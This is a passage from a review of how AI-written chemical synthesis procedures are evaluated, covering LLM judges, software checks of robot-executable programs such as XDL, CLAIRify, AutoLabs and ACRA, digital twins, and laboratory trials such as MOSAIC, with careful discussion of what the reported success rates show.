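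A GPT-4 judge graded the same answers and favoured those from GPT-4 without tools. Bran and colleagues attributed this to the answers being fluent and seeming complete, although the chemists found errors in them on close reading. They concluded that LLM judges could not yet replace experts where factual accuracy matters.

Some of the disagreement between the chemists and the LLM judge may come from their different instructions. The chemists had to grade whether the chemistry was correct, but the judge was told to consider only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was right. The judge, GPT-4, is also an old model, so the result is better evidence of how an LLM judge can fail than of how often current ones do.

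### AlchemyBench

The most detailed test of LLM judges on synthesis recipes is AlchemyBench, by Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*. They used GPT-4o to extract 17,667 recipes, covering ten types of technique, from 28,685 open-access articles on materials synthesis. They call the recipes "expert-verified", but the eight experts checked only ten of them, giving those ten high marks, including 4.7 out of 5 for correctness.

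A model gets a short summary of the target material, the synthesis method and the intended use. It has to predict the raw materials and their amounts, the equipment, the procedure, and the measurements that would confirm the product, with their expected results. The test recipes come from 1,641 articles published in 2024 or later, after the tested models' training data ended, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

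The judge compares the prediction with the published recipe and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of seven criteria, which are averaged into a final score. Only one criterion is whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the procedure. Two others reward similarity to the published recipe, so this method only partly avoids the problem of relying on a single reference answer. A recipe that got 1 for feasibility and 5 on everything else would average 4.4, which is higher than the mean score of any model in the study.

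To test whether LLM judges agree with people, Kim and colleagues had the eight experts, who were PhD candidates and people at master's level, grade 20 recipes that two models had written for ten materials. They measured agreement between the judges' scores and the experts' average with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. For overall scores, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 0.61 with all eight experts and 0.80 with the three who were most confident in their own grading. BLEU, which measures word overlap, had slightly negative correlations with both groups, so the judge was clearly better than text matching. But with only 20 recipes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.55 to 0.92, even if we treat the recipes as independent.

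Agreement is much weaker on some individual criteria. Kim and colleagues give these figures for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the August version they used as the judge for the main results.

| Criterion | ICC, eight experts | ICC, three most confident | Judge's correlation with the eight | Judge's correlation with the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
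| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Well-organised procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Similar to the published procedure | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Feasible procedure | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Suitable measurements | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Similar to the published results | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Feasibility matters most to anyone who wants to run the recipe, but the eight experts did not agree on it at all. Their average score was mostly noise, so no judge could be expected to match it. However, the three most confident experts did agree with one another (ICC 0.70), and the judge's correlation with them was still about zero. Disagreement among the experts therefore can't fully explain why the judge's scores didn't match theirs. The judge and the experts may have applied different criteria for feasibility, or the judge may have been bad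 at recognising it.

The table also suggests that relying on one expert is risky. For overall scores, the eight-person panel had an ICC of 0.68, which corresponds to only about 0.21 for a single member.

Kim and colleagues then used the August version of GPT-4o to grade five models or settings. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored highest, with 3.76 on recipes from high-impact journals and 3.89 on the rest. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.24 and 3.41. The August GPT-4o showed no obvious bias toward its own recipes, which ranked fourth of five on the first set and third on the second. Scores rose when models had similar recipes from the training set as examples. On the high-impact set, o3-mini reached about 4.0 with five examples, and the November GPT-4o reached 3.98 with 25. All of these models are now old, and the feasibility results make their scores weak evidence that anyone could have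 carried out the recipes.

### Checking a model's view of routes against 36 chemists

A language model can also help chemists choose among routes that another program has planned. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, now called Synthegy. A chemist describes the kind of route they want, for example one that forms a certain ring early. A conventional planning program then generates many routes, and the system turns each one into text. The language model goes through the reactions in each route, explains how well the route fits the request, and scores it.

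In the 2025 preprint, Bran and colleagues checked these scores with small programs that could, for example, find the step where a ring forms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance. Long routes were difficult for every model. The models often grouped several reactions together and missed details, or misplaced a reaction within the route. Bran and colleagues also found some of the models' assessments too optimistic.

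The version published in *Matter* in April 2026 adds a double-blind comparison with chemists. EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports that 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations, which matched the system's assessments 71.2% of the time on average. If each choice was between two options, guessing would give 50%, so the agreement is real but moderate. EPFL does not report how often the chemists agreed with each other, which we would need to know to judge the result properly. The model is almost as good as another chemist if two chemists typically agree about 75% of the time, but far behind if they agree 95% of the time. The study covers routes and strategy, so it doesn't show whether a model can spot a wrong amount or a missing wash in a full procedure.

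### The case for and against LLM judges

The best argument for LLM judges is that expert grading is slow. The experts in AlchemyBench needed 23 minutes on average to grade one recipe. At that rate, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to grade five models' answers to all 1,641 test items. A judge that sees the published recipe also has an easier task than a model writing one from scratch, so it may give useful grades even if it could not write a good recipe itself.

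LLM judges can also be more consistent than people, who get tired and whose standards drift, but they can repeat the same mistakes. Averaging the grades of eight chemists cancels out many of their errors if those errors are unrelated, but averaging eight runs of the same model does not help much if it has the same misconception every time.

Grading by a language model is most worrying when the writer and the judge are the same model, or were trained on similar data. The same error that puts an unworkable reaction into a procedure may then lead the judge to approve it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SureRoute*, cite earlier research in which models often failed to correct their own answers without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. They warn that the problem grows if developers train a model on answers it has approved, because its confident mistakes become training data.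 Zhou and colleagues work for XtalPi, which is developing a rule-based checker as an alternative, so they have an interest in this argument, but it seems sound.

Researchers can test for both problems by planting errors. In the QFANG study, GPT-5 scored procedures with one nonsensical reagent far below those with harmless changes, so at least one fairly recent judge penalized blatant errors even in fluent text. Subtle errors are harder to catch. On *BioProBench*, even the model that caught the most planted errors missed many of them and flagged many sound steps as wrong.

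A rubric written by experts probably helps, because the judge only has to check specific statements and is less likely to reward an impressive style. It also makes the grading easier for a person to audit. Liu and colleagues at OpenAI say they checked the automated *LifeSciBench* scores against those of independent experts using the same rubrics, but they give no figures for how well the two agreed. The way a score is reported also matters, since the best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 58% of the available points on average but passed only 36% of the tasks.

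### Grades and results at the bench

None of these studies of LLM judges checked whether procedures with higher grades work better in the laboratory. AlchemyBench and Synthegy compared a model's judgements with people's, and *LifeSciBench* tests written answers. Agreement with experts is useful evidence, but experts can be wrong about what will work, and the members of the AlchemyBench panel did not agree with each other about feasibility.

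ChemCrow comes closest to testing whether grades predict success in the laboratory, because the researchers graded its answers and also had it run four syntheses on a robotic platform, all of which gave the intended compound. One of these compounds, the insect repellent DEET, was also among the graded tasks. GPT-4 on its own was graded higher than ChemCrow on that task, but the paper doesn't report a laboratory run of GPT-4's answer. Even if it did, one compound would be far too few to show whether the grades predict success.

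In a proper test, researchers would collect grades for a large set of procedures, have operators run the procedures without knowing the grades, and compare the grades with the results. Some of the results could come from laboratory trials that compare models' procedures with experts'. The researchers would also have to run some of the procedures that received poor grades. Otherwise, they would learn which approvals were mistaken but not how many sound procedures the graders had rejected.

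## Software checks of whether a machine could run the procedure

Chemists who grade a written procedure tend to fill in its gaps without noticing. They know roughly how much "a few drops" of acid is, but a robot needs a volume. Researchers who want a robot to run a procedure therefore convert the text into a program and check it with software before starting the experiment. Passing the check is good evidence that a machine could carry out the steps, but weak evidence that they would give the product.

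### From a sentence to device commands

The common instruction "heat at reflux" means heating to the solvent's boiling point, which the text may not state. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Chemical Description Language (XDL), developed at the University of Glasgow to make such details explicit. An XDL program lists the hardware, the chemicals and the steps in order. Each step has a name and properties. An Add step, for example, has a vessel, a substance and an amount. The 2020 version had 44 kinds of step. The software tracks each vessel's contents as the program runs.

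Their worked example is a sentence that calls for 125 mL of acetic acid, added with stirring, and then 15 hours of heating at 87 °C. It goes through three conversions:

1. A translation program splits the sentence into two steps, "add 125 mL of acetic acid to the reactor" and "heat the reactor to 87 °C". The sentence mentions stirring only once, so the program has to settle whether the stirring continues during the heating. A chemist can correct that choice on screen.
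2. The software matches the steps to a map of the robot, which shows which flask holds the acetic acid, which pump and valve connect it to the reactor, and which heater warms the reactor. It checks that 87 °C is between the heater's lowest and highest temperatures.
3. A compiler breaks each step into commands for single devices. To add the acid, the valve turns to the flask, the pump draws in liquid, the valve turns to the reactor and the pump pushes the liquid out. With a 25 mL syringe, the pump would do this five times.

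The XDL steps don't depend on the machine, so different robots can run the same program if they have the necessary hardware.

Translating prose into actions was the weak point. Mehr and colleagues used SynthReader, a program with 16,582 fixed text patterns, and warned users not to trust its output blindly. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, describes an early neural network that converted sentences into actions and got 61% of test sentences exactly right. At that rate, about 8% of five-sentence procedures would be error-free if errors in different sentences were independent.

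### What a checker can catch

A validity check looks for places where the program breaks the language's rules. A simulation runs the program step by step on a virtual copy of the hardware. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes XDL's "simulation mode" as a final check before a real run on the Chemputer, the Glasgow group's modular synthesis robot. Some systems also compare the program with the original text.

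Suppose a robot with a 125 mL flask and a heater that reaches 150 °C has to make aspirin. The table shows what these checks could do about eight mistakes.

| Mistake in the program | Could software catch it? |
|---|---|
| No amount for the acetic anhydride | Yes, because an Add step must have an amount |
| 200 mL of water instead of 20 mL | Yes, if the simulator tracks volumes, because the flask would overflow |
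| Heating to 250 °C | Yes, because the heater cannot reach it |
| Filtering before anything is in the flask | Yes, if the simulator tracks contents |
| Adding the water before heating | Only by comparison with a correct recipe |
| 0.5 mL of anhydride instead of 5 mL | Only by comparison with a correct recipe |
| "Heating" at 20 °C | Only by comparison with a correct recipe |
| A faithful copy of a recipe that doesn't work | No |

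The robot can physically carry out all the mistakes in the last four rows. Software would miss mistakes like these when a language model writes a procedure for a new compound, because there is no correct recipe to compare it with. These checks are therefore most useful for translation, where a person has already chosen the chemistry, and most published tests are of translation.

### CLAIRify and the verification loop

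Early language models had very little XDL in their training data. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 could not write any valid XDL when simply asked for it. Their system, CLAIRify, includes a description of the language in the prompt and runs a rule-based verifier on each program the model writes. The verifier checks that the file is readable, that every step exists in XDL and has the right properties, and that the program declares every vessel and chemical it uses. If there are errors, the model receives a list of them with its faulty program and tries again, up to ten times.

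CLAIRify produced valid programs for 105 of 108 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, compared with 92 for SynthReader. CLAIRify needed an average of 2.6 checks per procedure. Almost half of the 642 errors that the verifier found were missing properties.

Skreta and colleagues also varied the feedback given to GPT-3, using ten other procedures. It never produced a valid program when it was given its faulty program and told only that it was wrong. Without the program, it succeeded on 30% of the procedures when given the latest list of errors and on 50% when given all the errors so far. It succeeded on 100% when given both the program and the latest errors. Ten procedures are too few for precise percentages, but the difference between 0% and 100% is too large to be chance.

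Because the loop continues until the verifier finds no errors, it tends to produce programs that pass. The 105 valid programs therefore show that GPT-3 could learn to satisfy the verifier's rules, but those rules omitted much of the chemistry. Some programs reused a vessel without washing it. Others set the temperature to "boiling point" and the time to "until it becomes white", and a heater cannot carry out either instruction.

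One of the paper's examples of a good translation has a worse fault, which Skreta and colleagues don't mention. The original instructions are to cool one solution to 0 °C and add another to it drop by drop. The program cools the wrong vessel while it is still empty, then combines the two solutions without specifying slow addition. The program is valid XDL, but the mistake could matter a lot because chemists often cool a mixture and add a reactant slowly to keep a reaction under control.

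Chemists who compared the two systems' programs preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, with no preference in the other 20. Nobody ran the 108 programs in a laboratory. The robot demonstrations used kitchen chemistry, such as changing the colour of red cabbage juice with vinegar or baking soda.

### AutoLabs: checking steps and amounts

CLAIRify's verifier checked whether an amount was present but not whether it was right. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) measured errors in amounts. Their system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a plain-language request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that prepares many vials at once. A supervising agent passes the work to other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add heating and stirring, and write out the steps. After a self-check,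 code that is mostly rule-based converts the steps into the robot's file, because the researchers found it more reliable than a language model.

The researchers tested it on five preparations and wrote a reference procedure for each.

| Preparation | Steps in the reference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calibration samples | 6 | Few, as this is a basic test |
| 2. Electrolyte solutions | 11 | Calculating with a diluted stock solution |
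| 3. Imine synthesis | 17 | Many combinations on one plate |
| 4. Ester synthesis with diluted samples | 21 | Cooling, then transfer to a second plate |
| 5. Ester synthesis at six reaction times | 15 | Timers and transfers between plates |

The study compared 20 configurations and ran each one ten times. The configurations differed in the model (GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or a mixture of the two), whether one agent or several did the work, whether the agents had calculation tools, and what kind of self-check they used. Whenever the system asked a question, it received a scripted reply to use its best judgement.

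To score the steps, the researchers used F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's steps that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference steps that the model included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a model writes ten steps for the nine-step aspirin procedure and eight of them match. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80, recall is 8/9 = 0.89, and F1 is 0.84. In AutoLabs, a match needs the same type of action on the same plate, with nearly the same name for the chemical or setting. The amount doesn't count. A second measure, the normalised root-mean-square error (nRMSE), covers the amounts:

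nRMSE = √(average of (generated amount − reference amount)²) / (largest reference amount − smallest reference amount)

The average is over every chemical in every vial, and a perfect procedure scores 0.

The choice of model had the largest effect on errors in the amounts. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini throughout reduced the average nRMSE by 75% with a single agent and by 83% with several, to about 0.03. The abstract's figure of over 85% "in complex tasks" is near the top of the range. The reduction was 89% for the electrolyte solutions with several agents, but only about 60% (from 0.25 to 0.10) for the fourth preparation with a basic single agent.

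For the electrolyte solutions, the request specified a 1% stock solution of an additive, but GPT-4o treated the stock as if it were pure additive. A 500 µL sample with 0.4% additive needs 2 µL of the additive, and therefore 200 µL of stock. GPT-4o's procedure would put only 2 µL of stock in the vial, and the robot would have carried out this instruction without an error message.

On the difficult multi-plate syntheses, the best F1 scores were above 0.89. For a 21-step procedure, this means about two missing steps and two surplus ones. The highest average over all five preparations was about 0.87. The preprint, *AutoLabs* (2025), called such results "near-expert", while the published version says more cautiously that the system approaches the expert-written references.

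Many of the surplus steps were harmless, because o3-mini tended to add the water in several portions instead of one. Missing steps were more worrying. The systems left out a required cooling step about half the time when the request didn't mention it, but almost never when it did.

A procedure can do well on both scores and still contain an important error. In the fifth preparation, each vial needs 100 µL of catalyst solution and roughly 1,500 µL of water. If a procedure gave every vial only 10 µL of catalyst solution, its F1 would be perfect and its nRMSE would be about 0.03, which is as good as the best configurations achieved on average. But the experiment is meant to measure how fast the reactions go, and with less catalyst they would go more slowly.

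Self-checks against a list of specific points, such as units and waiting times, improved the steps. An open-ended review of the whole procedure reduced errors in amounts by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other groups of configurations. However, this review always used o3-mini, even when GPT-4o had written the procedure, so some of the benefit probably came from the stronger model. The calculation tools had mixed effects. In one case, an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the tool returned the wrong concentration.

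The reference procedures also caused some apparent errors. On the imine synthesis, the rank correlation between the generated and reference step orders averaged 0.61, where 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.93 when the researchers rewrote the reference in another valid order.

People did not reliably catch what the software missed. On the easier preparations, the system wrote worse procedures when three users without chemical expertise answered its questions than when a script told it to use its judgement. An expert on the robot got better results but still overlooked missing stirring rates and incorrect vial cap assignments.

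The published version adds tests on the robot's own software. Files for the first four preparations always loaded, but those for the fifth occasionally had problems. All five procedures from the expert's sessions also passed a simulation in which the robot's arms stay still. The robot physically carried out only the first two preparations, which mix ingredients without making a new compound, so the three syntheses have no laboratory results to compare with their scores. Current models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than GPT-4o and o3-mini did.

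### From published papers to a robot

*Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) reports laboratory runs of syntheses that had first been checked in software. Its system, ACRA, extracts procedures from papers, fills in missing details from databases and filters out those too incomplete to run. GPT-4o then translates the rest into XDL. Each program must pass a validity check, a comparison with the original text by another GPT-4o agent, and a simulation on a specific robot. As in CLAIRify, the model receives any errors and tries again, here up to six times.

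| Stage | Number tested | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting procedures from ten papers | 717 | 427 judged executable | 201 judged incomplete, 89 general templates |
| Validity check | 150 | 149 | 1 |
| Comparison with the text, then simulation | 149 | 142 | 7 |
| Laboratory run | 6 | 5 | 1 |

We can't multiply these rates to get an overall success rate, because the stages used different procedures. The 717 came from papers, the 150 came from the collection that Skreta and colleagues had used, and the researchers chose the six syntheses as demonstrations. The 150 were drawn as three separate samples of 50. If the collection still had 108 procedures, some must have appeared in more than one sample, which would make the 95% pass rate less certain than it looks.

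The largest share of procedures from papers failed at the first step, where the system classified 28% as incomplete. This figure is rough, because a manual check of 39 procedures found that only about two-thirds were classified correctly. The system classified 48 of 57 procedures from a German teaching manual as executable, a much higher share than for the papers. Teaching manuals are for beginners, so they may omit fewer details.

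Pagel and colleagues then removed the sources of help one at a time, testing 75 procedures each time. With all the help available, 93% passed every check. Without the earlier translations, the notes on ambiguous wording and the chemical data, 85% did. This difference of six procedures could be partly due to chance. One program written without this help set too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution. It still passed every check, including the simulation, because the heater could reach that temperature.

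Some steps have no equivalent in XDL, so the model has to approximate them. One procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath. The robot could not do this, so the model lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C. It also replaced "dropwise" with a ten-minute transfer, and it estimated how much liquid would bring a solution to the right pH because the robot could not control pH. These are sensible guesses, but only a laboratory run can test them. The researchers proposed 26 additions to XDL based on 350 steps it could not express.

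Four of the six syntheses ran on a Chemputer and two on an Opentrons OT-2, a commercial pipetting robot. Five gave the intended product. The 95% Wilson interval for this success rate is 44% to 97%, which is valid only if the targets were chosen at random. The yields are for crude rather than isolated products, although the researchers checked purity by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by their response to a magnetic field.

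The failed synthesis was of a sugar derivative. The published procedure called for extracting the mixture 30 times, which the model treated as a misprint and changed to three. The robot ran the procedure, but none of the starting material reacted. The change can't have caused the failure, because the extraction comes after the reaction. A chemist who followed the published text closely also failed to make the compound, and Pagel and colleagues concluded that the procedure was not reproducible without substantial changes. The program had passed the software checks, so this is a real example of the last row in the aspirin table.

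### Rehearsing in a digital twin

The simulations above model the robot's commands and limits but not the room around it. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular laboratory, including the shapes and positions of its equipment, that researchers keep matched to the real one. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto system in which agents running on GPT-6 Astra build the twin themselves. The agents use photographs, model numbers and the devices' control interfaces to find or build a 3D model of each device. A camera on the robot's arm then takes pictures from several positions, and the agents adjust the virtual equipment until the virtual views match the pictures. The virtual devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so an agent can rehearse a plan in the twin and then send it to the laboratory.

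The main demonstration was the preparation of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that give off light, on a 96-well plate. The system wrote a pipetting program of 236 commands and tested it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version. It then recorded a digital fingerprint of the checked file so that the equipment would refuse to run the program if it had changed since the check.

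After the pipetting, a robotic arm moved the plate through 19 stages to a sealer and an optical reader. The twin was accurate enough to plan the arm's path between instruments, but gripping and inserting the plate required millimetre precision, so the arm also relied on cameras and force sensors. After eight hours, light from some of the wells was consistent with growing quantum dots. A person had provided the initial information, approved the plan and prepared the stock solutions. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate.

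Bai and colleagues also compared a model of liquid flow with measurements on another automated platform. In 12 tests not used to calibrate the model, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, liquid arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. These tests used only a solvent and nitrogen, with the lamp that drives the reactions switched off. They are good evidence that the model can predict arrival times, but they don't test whether the liquid will have reacted on the way.

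Some of the paper's most ambitious examples exist only in simulation, including a buffer preparation that moves between workstations and a robot that takes samples to another floor by lift. Bai and colleagues warn that their collision checks cover only the shapes in the model, and that chemical hazards need other checks. Some real devices also failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not detect the failure.

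## Bench trials of AI-written procedures

In a prospective trial, a model writes a procedure and people then run it in the laboratory. This directly measures the outcome that text comparisons, grades and simulations are meant to predict. Many of these trials have no expert arm, meaning that no chemist wrote a procedure for the same compound for comparison. They can show that AI-written procedures sometimes work, but to learn how often, we also need to know who chose the targets, what the chemists could change, how many attempts they made, what they counted as success and which results they left out.

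### How MOSAIC divides up chemistry

MOSAIC is a system that writes procedures for organic reactions. Chemists at Yale University built it with scientists from the US branch of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. They described it in a 2025 preprint, *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models Guides Realization of de novo Chemical Synthesis*, and in *Nature* in January 2026. According to the preprint, the team used it to make more than 35 new compounds, including pharmaceuticals, materials, agrochemicals and cosmetics.

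MOSAIC does not rely on one large model for all of chemistry. The team divided known reactions into about 2,500 regions and trained a small specialist model, or "expert", for each. Haote Li's code repository, *MOSAIC*, lists the main steps:

1. A program turns the molecules in each reaction into a fingerprint, which is a long list of numbers recording the structural features they contain.
2. A neural network, called a kernel metric network, converts the fingerprints into positions on a kind of map, where similar reactions should lie close together.
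3. A clustering program places centres on the map and assigns each reaction in the Pistachio database to a centre. A region consists of all the points that are closer to its own centre than to any other. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi region.
4. The team trains Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on reactions in general. It then trains a separate version further on the reactions in each region.

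A new reaction goes to the expert whose region it falls in, which is the expert with the nearest centre. Suppose the map were flat, with three centres at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). A reaction at (1, 1) is 1.4 units from the first centre, so the first expert writes the procedure. A reaction at (−7, −7) also goes to the first expert, because the other two centres are even further away. But it is 9.9 units from the first centre, and the expert may never have been trained on anything like it.

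This is why MOSAIC needs a measure of confidence. Gaulin, in *Yale Launches AI Platform That Generates Experimental Chemistry Protocols*, says it indicates how closely a proposed synthesis matches the models' expertise. In the flat example, the reaction at (1, 1) would get high confidence and the one at (−7, −7) low confidence. This measures how familiar a reaction is, not its probability of success, and only laboratory results can show how familiarity relates to success.

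(The preprint gives the number of experts as 2,489, while the repository and Gaulin give 2,498. The difference doesn't affect the argument.)

### What a success rate of 71% could mean

MOSAIC's reported success rate is 71%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review by Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), repeats this figure without giving the number of attempts or defining success. The preprint's abstract and Gaulin's article mention the 35 compounds but not how many attempts it took to make them. None of these accounts explains who picked the targets or whether the chemists could edit a procedure before running it.

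If the chemists tried each target once and made 35 compounds, a success rate of 71% implies about 49 attempts and 14 failures. The 95% Wilson interval for 35 successes in 49 attempts is 58% to 82%. It would be wider if many of the targets were closely related.

The same 71% could reflect a much lower success rate per run if the chemists had more than one try at each target. If they tried each target up to twice and counted it as a success when either run worked, a 46% chance of success per run would be enough to reach 71%, because both runs would fail 0.54 × 0.54 = 29% of the time. With up to three tries, a 34% chance per run would be enough.

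The success rate depends just as much on the choice of targets. The preprint names three types of reaction that MOSAIC handled: Buchwald–Hartwig amination, which joins carbon to nitrogen; Suzuki coupling, which joins carbon to carbon; and olefin metathesis, which swaps the ends of double bonds between molecules. All three are standard methods with a large literature, although the preprint calls them challenging and individual examples can be. A compound can be new even if the reaction that makes it is routine. For example, a model that succeeded with 90% of routine targets and 30% of unusual ones would have an overall success rate of 70% if two-thirds of the targets were routine, but 50% if one-third were.

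Despite these gaps, MOSAIC's results are much stronger evidence than a text benchmark. Nobody had made the compounds before, so the models could not have memorised procedures for them. The models had probably seen procedures for similar compounds, but chemists also work from similar examples when planning a new synthesis. With more than 35 successes, luck is also an unlikely explanation. The results show that MOSAIC can write working procedures for new compounds, but they don't show how reliable it would be on targets that somebody else chose.

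### Whether confidence predicts success

A good confidence measure could be more useful than a high success rate, since chemists could run the promising procedures and check the doubtful ones. To test such a measure, researchers would record the confidence assigned to each procedure before running it, then compare success rates between the high- and low-confidence groups. Neither the preprint's abstract nor Gaulin's article includes this comparison for MOSAIC.

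A trial of this size could detect only a large effect. Suppose that 21 of 25 high-confidence procedures worked (84%) and 14 of 24 low-confidence ones did (58%). The difference would be 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so the evidence would be borderline. If chemists ran only the high-confidence procedures, they would have no comparison group.

Some confident failures also seem likely, because a small change can stop a reaction without making it look unfamiliar. In *Crucible*, Liu and colleagues describe a reaction mixture containing an additive that might poison the palladium catalyst. The language model GLM-5.3 dismissed this possibility as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. GLM-5.3 estimated the yield directly, whereas MOSAIC's confidence measure is based on how familiar a reaction is. That measure could make the same mistake,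 because the additive hardly changes which known reactions this one resembles.

There is some evidence that newer models can identify weak points in their own plans. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic with four targets that three professors' laboratories had synthesized but not yet published. Three Claude models each planned one route to every target without access to the literature, and nobody edited or selected the results. The professors reviewed the twelve routes without knowing which model had written which. Some of the steps they doubted were ones the models had listed as most likely to fail.

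The professors could compare the routes with chemistry their own groups had tried, so their opinions were better informed than an ordinary reader's. Two of them put the routes at the level of a beginning graduate student. However, nobody ran the models' routes, so the test can't show whether the steps that worried both the models and the professors would have failed. Anthropic was also testing its own products.

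### Growing two-dimensional semiconductors at Duke

Two-dimensional semiconductors are crystals only a few atoms thick. Researchers usually grow them by chemical vapour deposition, in which vapours react in a hot furnace and leave a solid film on a surface. The procedure is mostly a list of settings, such as temperatures, gas flows and times. A recipe from another laboratory often needs adjustment because furnaces differ.

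In August 2026, Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University, working with Google, published a preprint on choosing these settings with a language model. Sun Tao interviewed Wang about it in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the laboratory to AI", 2026). The group gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think published results and the limits of the lab's equipment, and the model recommended settings. With those settings, the group grew single layers of molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each on the first attempt. Wang said students had expected to spend months on trial and error.

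Getting all three right on the first attempt is impressive, but with only three attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 44% to 100%. Even this is too narrow for other materials, because the three are chemically similar and researchers have studied them all extensively. The students' estimate of several months is also a weak comparison. To measure how much time the model saved, the group needed to run settings chosen by a person in the same furnace.

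The group also tried to make a MXene, a layered material usually composed of a metal with carbon or nitrogen, by a method new to the group. The model suggested using a more stable powder in place of a toxic ingredient that reacts violently in air, then wrote more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw a characteristic signal of the target material, but they had not yet confirmed its atomic structure. This could count as one success in about 25 runs, or as no confirmed successes so far. The runs were also not independent trials of the model, because the researchers were searching for one set of conditions that worked.

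A mechanical engineering professor at City University of Hong Kong told Sun Tao that, if the semiconductor results hold up, the approach could need far fewer experiments than the statistical searches used in many self-driving laboratories. A computer scientist at the National University of Singapore said the next step was to turn single successes into a stable success rate, and then to try other materials and equipment. That order seems right. Growing each film ten more times with the same settings would show whether they are reliable, while trying new materials would test whether the model can choose good settings in general.

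### Routes that chemists revised before running them

In some trials, the model supplies a plan and chemists adapt it into a procedure they are willing to run. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two such syntheses. The system, from Nanjing University and Guangxi University, uses a language model to coordinate programs that suggest individual reactions, check whether starting materials are for sale and score whole routes. The targets, C1 and C2, were complex molecules that incorporate the cancer drugs doxorubicin and dasatinib, respectively.

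The chemists made both compounds, but only after changing the routes. For C1, they worried that an acid group would interfere with one of the reactions, so they started from a version with a protecting group, a temporary cap that keeps part of a molecule from reacting. They also moved a Suzuki coupling from late in the route to the beginning. They expected the late coupling to give a poor yield on such a crowded molecule and possibly break a bond formed earlier. C2 needed smaller changes, mainly to the starting materials and experimental details.

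Xie and colleagues say these two demonstrations are not an estimate of how often the system would succeed by itself. The chemists ran the revised routes, so the results don't show whether the original ones would have failed. Experienced chemists sometimes fix problems that would not have occurred.

The same paper shows that a route can score well in a computer evaluation and still be far from a finished procedure. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the coordinating model, the system's first-choice route passed an automated audit for 97.9% of 190 benchmark targets. A chemist who reviewed 59 of the system's routes reached the same verdict as the audit on 57, although the review was not blind and covered only six targets. The audit checks for serious faults, such as carbon atoms with no source or a reagent that can't cause the change shown. It does not optimise the conditions, and a route that passes can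 still have poor yields or need its reactions reordered.

The yields for C1 also show how much a success rate depends on its criterion. The main sequence had seven steps, with isolated yields of 52%, 57%, 64%, 73%, 89%, 69% and 67%. The success rate is seven out of seven if any isolated product counts, five out of seven (71%) if a step has to reach 60%, and two out of seven (29%) if it has to reach 70%. Multiplying the seven yields gives an overall yield of 5.7% for C1, compared with 29% over six steps for C2.

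People and models can also work together to find conditions for a single reaction. Kumar and colleagues describe a trial of Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. The researchers used it to look for a suitable solvent and ligand (a molecule that attaches to the catalyst and changes how it behaves) for a previously unreported Suzuki coupling. They found a combination within 15 runs and isolated the product in 67% yield. This measures how quickly the search succeeded rather than how often Chemma's first suggestion works.

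### Proposals that never reach the bench

Laboratory work is slow, so researchers rarely run everything a model proposes, and screening can rule out almost all of it. For *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven models to find new insulating materials that could carry heat out of computer chips, and to write a recipe for making each one as a thin film. The models found more than 500 materials that looked promising in calculations. An LLM judge then graded the recipes with a rubric written by thin-film specialists, and only one recipe was good enough that a reviewer would attempt it.

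That recipe came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 80 recipes by this model that the judge graded, 65 had critical flaws, 14 were possible to attempt but unlikely to succeed, and one was plausible. All 43 recipes from another model, Kimi K3, had critical flaws. These targets are much harder to make than most new organic compounds, because a chemist can often make a new organic compound with a familiar reaction, but a new crystal may have no known method of preparation.

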